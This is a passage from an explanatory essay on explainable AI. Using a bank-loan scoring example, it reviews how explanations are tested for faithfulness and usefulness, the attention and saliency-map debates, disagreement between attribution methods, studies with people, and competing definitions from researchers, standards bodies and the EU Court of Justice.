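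Activation patching applies this idea to neural networks. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of one part from one run into the other, and measure how far the output moves:

share of the effect = (patched score − original score) ÷ (other score − original score)

Suppose the network gives our applicant a score of −0.6, and gives the same applicant a score of 0 with a debt of 24 per cent. To test whether a pattern of activity represents debt, a researcher copies it from the second run into the first. If the score rises to −0.1, the pattern accounts for 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 per cent, of the effect of changing the debt. The researcher would still have to find out how the rest of the effect reaches the score.

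In a cruder test, researchers set all of the network's weights to random values and check whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, it can't have depended on what the network had learned. According to Nauta and colleagues, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test and found that some heat maps of important pixels looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. People could easily find such a map convincing, because the outline of a bird looks like a reason to call something a bird. Failing the test is strong evidence against an explanation, but an explanation can pass and still be wrong, because a change shows only that it depends on the network in some way.

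### Asking people to predict, act or rate

A simulatability test measures how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its behaviour. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input, and say what the model will output. If a bank uses the model to assess applicants, participants have to predict whether it will refuse an applicant, even if they think refusal would be wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what would have to change to get a different one. The score is the share of correct answers. It means little without a comparison group that saw no explanation, because if the model approves 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always answers "approve" will be right 80 per cent of the time.

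The choice of questions matters as much here as the choice of reference case did for faithfulness. Suppose participants read that our applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 24 per cent. They can easily predict the decision for someone with the same income and address history and a debt of 22 per cent. Many would probably give the wrong answer, "refuse", for the colleague with a debt of 30 per cent and ten years at one address. If they are asked what our applicant should change, they can copy the answer from the explanation without understanding the model. Someone with the full formula could answer all three questions, given time and a calculator.

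A task-performance test measures whether people do better at something they need to do. The bank could randomly send half of its refused applicants the debt limit and the other half its usual letter, then count how many in each group get a loan within a year. If 30 in 100 succeed with the new letter and 20 in 100 with the old one, the effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment matters because some people will get a pay rise or inherit money whatever the bank writes. For loan officers, the bank could count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Such studies are slow and expensive, and a result for one bank's customers may not hold elsewhere, but they come closest to testing whether an answer is usable.

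A much quicker test is to ask people to rate an explanation from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that many studies did little more than ask, "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others had people compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one that almost anything would beat, such as one with grammatical errors. Ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether a letter is confusing or rude, but an applicant can't rate its truth without some other way to check it.

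### Counting what the bank has disclosed

Under the broad definition, an auditor can test a bank by listing what it should explain and counting how many of those things it has explained. The result depends on the list. A letter that gives only the reason for the refusal covers one of the ICO's six types of explanation, but nothing on a list of data, bias and energy.

A simple count also doesn't measure quality, so a bank that named its data sources would earn the mark for data even if the records were wrong. An auditor could also award marks for accuracy, but would then have to inspect the records, which would be most of the work.

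The standard collections of metrics are little help here. Nauta and colleagues put fairness outside the scope of their review. Dembinsky and colleagues include a measure of efficiency, but it measures how long a method takes to compute an explanation, not how much electricity the bank's model uses.

### Scoring the loan explanations

We can now apply these tests to four things the bank might send. For the usefulness test, we assume that the applicant responds to a comparison by matching the reference applicant on whichever figure lowered the score most. Our applicant owes €12,000, which is 30 per cent of their income.

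| What the bank sends | Faithfulness, average applicant | Faithfulness, barely approved applicant | What the applicant does | Data, bias and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the average applicant | 1 | −0.42 | Repays €4,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Comparison with the barely approved applicant | −0.42 | 1 | Seeks a €20,000 pay rise | 0 of 3 |
| "With debt of 24 per cent you would have been approved" | Does not apply | Does not apply | Repays €2,400 | 0 of 3 |
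| A page on data, bias and energy | Does not apply | Does not apply | Has nothing to act on | 3 of 3 |

An applicant who followed either comparison would eventually get a loan, but would pay more than necessary. The first would lead them to repay €1,600 too much, because the average applicant is well above the pass mark. The second is worse for most people because it gives debt a contribution of 0. The applicant may conclude that paying off debt is pointless, when it is probably the easiest way to get approved. The counterfactual gives the exact amount to repay. Nauta and colleagues list a metric of this kind, pragmatism, which measures how hard a counterfactual is to act on.

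These figures depend on a guess about how applicants respond. Some might see "debt" at the top of the list and pay off everything they owe, and others might give up. The bank could find out only by watching what applicants do, and the counterfactual might turn out to be less helpful than it looks here.

The page on data, bias and energy might still meet the campaigner's needs, and the campaigner could reasonably score the other three letters zero.

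### What researchers actually measure

Machine-learning researchers mostly test faithfulness. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, about 56 per cent claimed to test it, and 11 per cent claimed to have run a user study. Only 11 per cent formally defined what explanations should achieve, so at least 45 per cent claimed to test faithfulness without formally defining that goal. As the loan example shows, a researcher without such a definition can choose the reference case that suits the method, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. The language model that read the papers recorded only what they claimed and did not assess the quality of the tests.

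The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who were less systematic. The team asked them how they had checked that their explanations were correct, allowing more than one answer.

| How they checked | Number of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
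| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 3 |

The most popular method, checking whether an explanation agrees with an expert, is doubtful. Such an explanation is coherent, in Nauta and colleagues' sense, but the model may have ignored the expert's reasons and used something else. The five people who expected their explanations to be correct reasoned similarly, saying the explanations were consistent with their expectations. Fifteen of the 34 said they hadn't known how to check quality. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. They may be right, but people who can't check an explanation would find it hard to notice when it has misled them.

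Suh and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure for studies with people, 0.7 per cent of papers on explainable AI. They found 18,254 such papers in Scopus, a research database, and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation with people.

Both 0.7 per cent and 11 per cent can be right, because they measure different things. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at papers mainly about explainability from three machine-learning conferences, and used a language model to answer questions about each paper. Suh and colleagues started with a far more mixed collection, including any paper with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in its title or abstract. They then counted only papers whose title or abstract used particular words for human testing. The search terms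 included "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have been neither read nor counted as testing with people.

The 0.7 per cent is best understood as a minimum. If 11 per cent is roughly correct, the three conferences alone produced about 65 papers with user studies in around two years, half as many as Suh and colleagues found for a decade. The rest of the field is unlikely to have produced so few. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine studies out of ten, the true figure would be only 7 per cent. That is a fair point, and 11 per cent is not much better, but the paper's title presents the minimum as an estimate.

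User studies were more common in other samples. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found user studies in 22 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in about 19 per cent of explainability papers at a computer-vision conference in 2025 and 20 per cent at a language-processing one. The share varies a good deal between samples, but in all of them most papers had no user study.

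Many of the existing studies are weak. A third of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence. Only 23 per cent of the user studies in that review involved experts in the relevant field, and these made up about 5 per cent of all the papers. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

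Researchers have many metrics that don't involve people. Dembinsky and colleagues collected more than 400 from 362 sources and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness and twelve measure plausibility. Only six involve altering the model, mostly by scrambling or retraining it, so the review contains little that resembles activation patching. Published work had applied only two of the groups to explanations in ordinary language, which language models now produce constantly.

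The most common approach, with 119 sources, compares an explanation with a known correct answer. Sometimes the answer comes from artificial data, built so that researchers know which inputs matter. At other times it comes from people who have marked the parts of a picture or text they consider important. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that with these human markings, the metric tends to measure plausibility even when researchers use it to test faithfulness.

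Few of the metrics have a passing score. A bank could learn that one explanation scored 0.8 and another 0.6, but not whether the first was good enough to send to an applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing the score with that of a random explanation, which at least shows whether the method is better than guessing.

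## What happens when the tests disagree

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Sometimes this happens because researchers mean different things by "explanation", and sometimes because they disagree about what a model or a person does. To find out which, we can give each meaning its own name and check whether the researchers still expect different results from the same experiment.

Suppose one analyst goes by the weights and says years at the address is the most important input to the loan formula, while another goes by the Shapley values and says debt is. Both would predict the same score for any applicant, so they disagree only about what "important" means. If two analysts disagree about whether the bank's network uses the applicant's district, they disagree about how the network behaves, and they can settle it by changing the district and running the network again.

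### Are attention weights explanations?

Many language networks use attention, which gives each word in a text a weight and combines the words in those proportions. If a network classifies a film review as negative and gives most of the weight to "waste", that word may still not be the reason for the classification.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* against treating attention weights as explanations. They reasoned that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions.

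To check the agreement, they trained networks on tasks such as classifying reviews, finding diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about news stories. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's input. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task. Rankings based on how much the output changed when each word was removed agreed just as weakly with attention.

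These networks read each text forwards and backwards, so what they store for "waste" also reflects the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspected this was the cause. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

They then changed only the attention weights of a trained network. Shuffling the weights for one negative review typically moved the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. For the same review, one such set favoured "was" over "waste" and gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital records that the network classified as diabetic, perhaps because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis.

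In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. The reviews in one dataset averaged 179 words, and the network reduces each review to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Similarly, countless sets of three numbers add up to the loan score of −0.6, but that doesn't make the formula's own terms of 2.0, −3.0 and 0.4 arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had also set the alternative weights from outside the network, one text at a time, without showing that any network would produce them itself.

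Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore ran four tests of their own. The first checked whether the networks needed attention by forcing them to weight every word equally. They measured performance with F1, which is 1 for a model that misses no cases and raises no false alarms. On two sets of news texts, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Shuffling the weights was unlikely to make much difference on these datasets, so they dropped both. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

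Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. On single sentences from film reviews, the attention weights were similar each time. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied widely, which made the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found for those records less surprising.

They also trained new networks to copy the original's outputs while using different attention weights. This was harder than changing the attention weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On a set of full-length film reviews, one new network had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69.

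Finally, they gave different sets of attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word without its context, and measured how well it did with each.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
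| From the new network with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. The new network's weights were mostly of little help, except on the anaemia records, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something real about which words matter.

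Much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention can be "an" explanation without being "the" explanation, and that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations. If plausibility is enough, it doesn't matter that other attention weights would give the same prediction. But establishing plausibility requires asking people whether they find the highlighted words convincing, which neither team did.

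The two teams also came to agree that, for some tasks, a network can predict equally well with very different attention weights. They still hadn't shown whether the weights in a particular network reveal what its prediction depended on. Finding a second network with different weights can't settle this. The two loan programs described earlier give every applicant the same score by different steps, and the existence of one doesn't make a correct description of the other false. The simple model can't settle it either, because a list of informative words could help that model even if the original network made little use of them.

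Later researchers have narrowed the question. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova reacted by asking why anyone should rely on attention for faithful explanations when other measures exist for that purpose. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments, and cites work suggesting that the answer depends on the task. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that earlier formal arguments against attention were mistaken. They isolate the part of attention that affects the output, and report that it has a causal role in predictions on four datasets. They studied transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, so they could be right even if Jain and Wallace were also right about older networks.

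### Pictures that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied their randomisation test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layer nearest the output.

Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, did not change. These maps also most resembled an edge detector's outlines.

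Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not reflect the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

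Some methods roughly multiply each pixel by its gradient. Their maps still showed a recognisable bird after several stages of randomisation, but the signs were wrong, so the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

The loan formula shows how this can happen. Its terms are 2.0 for income, −3.0 for debt and 0.4 for years, so years ranks last by size. If we replace the three weights with random numbers between −1 and 1, years still ranks last about 94 per cent of the time, because its input value of 2 is much smaller than the 40 for income and the 30 for debt. But debt is now as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Someone who looked only at the ranking would think that the explanation had not changed.

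Later work made the case against guided backpropagation less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. In a photograph of a single bird, however, any method that picks out objects will highlight the bird, whatever the network has learned. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

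This conflict is about facts. Calling a convincing picture an explanation doesn't affect whether the picture changes when the network's weights change.

When saliency maps don't match experts' judgements, the fault could lie with the maps or with the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a test on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists, but that result alone can't show which was at fault.

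### Methods that rank inputs differently

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people apply several attribution methods to the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal for which a bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

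The data scientists rarely compared the numbers themselves. All but one said that values from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME reports the weights of a simple model and SHAP reports Shapley values. But they expected the methods to agree on which inputs came first, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of inputs that appear in both explanations' top k:

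feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) ÷ k

Rank agreement counts only inputs that also have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only those with the same sign.

The team compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news texts and photographs. For a network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the loan applications, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. On news texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which ranked regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

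These figures seem alarming, but exact explanations can disagree just as much. Here are two for our applicant.

| Position | The formula's weights | Shapley values, against the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Years (+0.20) | Debt (−1.0) |
| 2 | Debt (−0.10) | Years (−0.6) |
| 3 | Income (+0.05) | Income (−0.5) |

For the top two inputs, feature agreement is 1, rank agreement is 0 and sign agreement is 0.5. Staying longer raises anyone's score, so years has a positive weight, but its Shapley value is negative because our applicant has stayed for less time than average. The data scientists were right that the numbers aren't comparable, but that is also why they shouldn't have expected the order and signs to match.

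Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same settings, including the reference case and how they fill in missing inputs. A method is unstable if it gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings. If two methods calculate different quantities, we shouldn't expect them to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise compares only explanations of the same type, traces their differences to how they treat missing inputs and interactions, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

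Explanation methods can agree and all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns in its tests of explanations of flood detection from radar images. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. This might make models easier to explain, but developers who train for agreement can no longer treat it as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

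Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs in only 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

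The paper reports that 86 per cent of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This covers only the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness, which means checking the explanations against the model. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it is still worrying that so few suggested this check.

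### Predicting the model and making a decision

Researchers who define explanation through understanding often ask people to predict a model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this shows how explanations work when people have their own decision to make.

In two experiments, people saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

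| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions did equally well with both kinds of explanation and preferred the one that showed similar meals. People who judged the meals themselves preferred the explanation that showed ingredients, but they noticed more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. A designer could not have learned from the prediction test or the ratings which explanation better helped people catch those mistakes.

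The explanations helped overall. People got 46 per cent of the answers right on their own, 68 per cent with recommendations, and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations. The two kinds of explanation differed clearly only when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they studied only one task, and it was low-stakes.

The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention. Someone who has to predict what an AI will decide must study its explanation, while someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a smaller study that fits this idea, 11 people talked through their reasoning while judging meals, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. Having to talk may have made them think harder about the explanations.

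Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had already found a gap between predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model, a weighted sum much like the loan formula. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some participants saw the weights. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

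In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact model with its weights were best at predicting its output, so this version was the most interpretable by the test of simulatability. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

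People who could see the model's weights also did worse when the model made a serious mistake. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. They stayed closer to this estimate than people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

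Seeing a model's weights may not always make people worse at catching its mistakes. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The weights had probably distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. A loan officer busy checking the formula's arithmetic might likewise overlook a car loan the applicant had already repaid.

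The finding about mistakes comes largely from one invented flat. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the first experiment found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction. Still, the results are enough to refute the assumption that anyone who can predict a model will also notice when it is wrong.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Some explanations have the right form but add no information. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would sometimes accept an empty reason for a small request, and called such reasons "placebic", after the placebo. The bank might similarly write "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria", which is true but which the applicant already knew.

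*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared empty explanations with real ones in a chess lesson. Participants practised puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved new ones alone. During practice, one group read messages such as "This move is the most advantageous", another read ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and a third got no explanations. The researchers scored participants on speed and on how few moves they needed.

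During practice, the group with empty explanations had the highest average score, 0.130. In the test, its average fell to 0.102, while the group with real explanations averaged 0.129. The groups' ratings of the assistant and the lesson did not differ significantly. However, the group with real explanations did not score significantly higher in the test than the group with none, and the researchers had excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts, including unfinished ones and those with many mistakes.

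In a cleaner experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same team asked 189 people, in three equal groups, to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming their state pension. After each practice question, a real explanation might be that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. An empty one might be only that claiming at 70 would bring that person the most money.

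| Group | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 |
| Real explanations | 2.52 |

Real explanations led to significantly smaller errors than empty ones. The difference in errors between real explanations and no explanations fell just short of significance, but the group with real explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group with none. People were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were real or empty.

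The researchers rightly conclude that satisfaction ratings alone can't establish an explanation's quality, but their data don't show that every rating is worthless. The results were inconclusive on whether people found real explanations more helpful than empty ones. People who made smaller errors also tended to give higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of about 0.39) and to the explanations' helpfulness (about 0.32). Asking whether an explanation helped may therefore be more informative than asking whether people enjoyed the assistant. Empty explanations also didn't prove more satisfying than none in either experiment, although the researchers had expected them to.

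The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiments don't show how well any automatic method works. They also measured how well people learned a task, which is not quite the same as how well people understand a model. But the experiments show that people can be satisfied with an answer they can't use.

### What a clearer definition would settle

Many of the conflicts between attribution methods would disappear if researchers always stated which quantity they had calculated and what they had compared it with. Clearer terms would also let researchers replace the general question of whether attention is explanation with narrower, testable questions about particular networks.

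Some conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed on what "explanation" means. We can't learn from a definition whether people who predict a model well will also catch its mistakes, or whether two models that give the same answer do so for the same reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined the second question on 20 datasets by comparing attributions for pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8 per cent of the comparisons, at least one of the three most important inputs differed, and in 8.0 per cent none of the three matched. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models, which a shared definition would not remove. In one of its examples, sex is among the top three inputs for one model but not the other, so an auditor would flag only the first for possible discrimination.

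People can agree on the definitions and the facts and still have to choose which kind of explanation to use. Suppose a bank's loan officers prefer lists of reasons but catch more of the model's mistakes when they see similar past applications. If those mistakes lead to applicants being refused loans, the bank should show the officers past applications even though they prefer lists, because that prevents more wrong decisions.

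## Proposals for settling what the words mean

Some researchers want a single formal definition of explainability. Others would leave the definition to standards bodies and courts, deliberately keep several meanings, replace the word with names for the goals behind it, or let authors use any meaning they state. The choice affects what the bank would have to tell our applicant.

### One formal definition

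In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) list 27 open problems in the field. They say more research is needed partly because it is still unclear how people should use its terms. In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) blame unclear terms on definitions in ordinary language and propose a mathematical one. An advantage of a mathematical definition is that other people can work out exactly what it allows.

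Let A be an agent, which can be a person or a program, and let X be the thing to explain. I(X) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily A can make sense of X. To explain X is to produce another object, X′, that A finds more interpretable:

I(X′) > I(X)

Suppose X is the loan formula and A is an applicant who has never seen a weighted sum. The bank could offer the shortened formula, 2.4 − 0.10 × debt, as X′. If the applicant finds X′ easier to interpret, the bank has explained something. The bank explains by producing something easier to interpret, and the interpretation happens in the applicant's mind.

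Ciatto and colleagues also distinguish creating a new model from presenting the old one in a new way. If the bank prints the loan formula as a table of points, only the presentation changes. The shortened formula is a different model, which can give different answers.

The inequality alone would let in false explanations. "The bank refuses everyone" is much easier to understand than the formula, so it would qualify. Ciatto and colleagues therefore add a condition about fidelity. If M is the original model, M′ is the replacement and Z is a set of cases, then M′ is admissible only if

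Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ

Here Δf measures how far the two models differ on those cases, and δ is the largest difference we are willing to accept. They leave the choice of Δf open, so we will use the share of people about whom the two models disagree. Of the five people we used earlier to check the shortened formula, the bank refuses only our applicant. "The bank refuses everyone" is wrong about the other four, so its Δf is 0.8, which is above any sensible δ. The shortened formula is wrong about two of the five, so its Δf is 0.4.

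However, the framework also allows Z to contain a single case, so that people can explain one decision. If Z contains only our applicant, "The bank refuses everyone" is right about every case in Z, so the difference is 0 and the statement is admissible however strict we make δ. Fidelity excludes false explanations only if someone chooses enough cases to expose them. Because fidelity compares only outputs, it also can't be used to distinguish the two loan programs described earlier.

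The framework has two other weaknesses. Ciatto and colleagues say that nobody needs to measure I(X), because only the order matters. But they also call an explanation "clear" if it raises interpretability by more than a set margin, which we can't determine from an order alone. They could fix this by dropping the margin. The second weakness, which would be harder to fix, is that M′ must be a model of the same kind as M, with the same inputs and outputs. Perhaps the most useful sentence the bank could send is "With debt of 24 per cent you would have been approved", but it hardly fits the definition because it gives no decision about anybody else.

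In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach list 17 words that researchers often use interchangeably, and criticize circular definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". They define explainability by its effect on a person, as "insights that lead to understanding". The person uses what they already know to reason about transparent information from a model, and so comes to understand the model.

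The loan formula shows why people's background knowledge matters. An applicant who overlooked the units might conclude from the weights that the number of years at the address counts most. Sokol and Flach also allow a program to do some of the reasoning. For example, people can't follow a very large decision tree, but a program can search it for a similar case with a different result and report only what differs.

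Sokol and Flach would test whether an explanation worked by questioning the recipient, as a teacher tests a class. The questions have to go beyond what the recipient has read, because a student can memorise a textbook and still be unable to solve a related problem. The bank would have to ask our applicant about someone the letter didn't mention, such as a person with the same debt and ten years at one address.

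Two definitions from 2026 differ on these points. Leue and colleagues, who require provably correct information, also distinguish the system that gives the explanation from the system being explained. In their example, Bob gives up after trying several times to order from a smart coffee machine, and an app later tells him that the machine was cleaning itself. The distinction would help in the Austrian phone case, where one company refused the contract and another had calculated the score.

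Zhong defines interpretability as how far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make something understandable, with reasons or causes where the evidence supports them. Zhong calls these working definitions rather than measurement scales, and leaves the question of whether anyone understood to be tested by experiment.

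| Definition | Must the explanation be true of the model? | Must anyone understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciatto and colleagues | Close enough, on the chosen cases | Some agent must find it easier to interpret |
| Sokol and Flach | It must give insight into the model | Yes |
| Leue and colleagues | Yes, provably | It must measurably help the recipient |
| Zhong | Reasons and causes need evidence | No, it only has to aim at understanding |

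If the bank sent a correct letter that the applicant could not follow, it could count as an explanation under Zhong's definition but not under Sokol and Flach's. Anyone can use any of these definitions consistently, but someone who disagrees with the choices behind one has no reason to adopt it. Leue and colleagues compared four earlier definitions to unify them and produced a fifth definition.

### Leaving it to an authority

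A standards body or a court can settle the meaning of a word for practical purposes without persuading everyone. A bank could then no longer choose whichever definition it already meets.

Standards differ on what "explainability" means. NIST uses the word for an account of the mechanisms by which a system operates. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, uses it for a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. The 2021 transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE defines it as the extent to which the information available to a stakeholder "can be readily interpreted and understood" (quoted in an article by the telecoms company Orange).

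Suppose the bank tells our applicant only that debt was the most important factor. This mostly meets the ISO/IEC definition but not NIST's, because it doesn't describe how the formula works. It does very well on the IEEE's, because the applicant can easily understand the little information available. Publishing the formula as well would bring the bank closer to meeting NIST's definition but might reduce explainability in the IEEE's sense. A bank that relied only on the IEEE wording could therefore improve its result by disclosing less.

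The Court of Justice of the European Union had to interpret a different phrase in the Austrian phone case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The scoring company had told the customer that it gave some of her data equal weight, and sent her a score showing very good credit. Yet the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

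That court had appointed an expert to list what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. It also included scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The European judges began by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words for "useful", and the Romanian one uses a word for "relevant". The Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other and took all of them into account.

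The Court then reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest these decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. It therefore recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court can examine the details in private, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling.

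The Court's standard requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable to the person who receives it. "The bank refuses everyone" would fail because it is false, and a list of a network's weights would fail because nobody could follow it. But the Court didn't say whether the bank should compare our applicant with the average applicant or with the colleague. Its ruling also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, so it doesn't settle what "explainable" means in a software contract.

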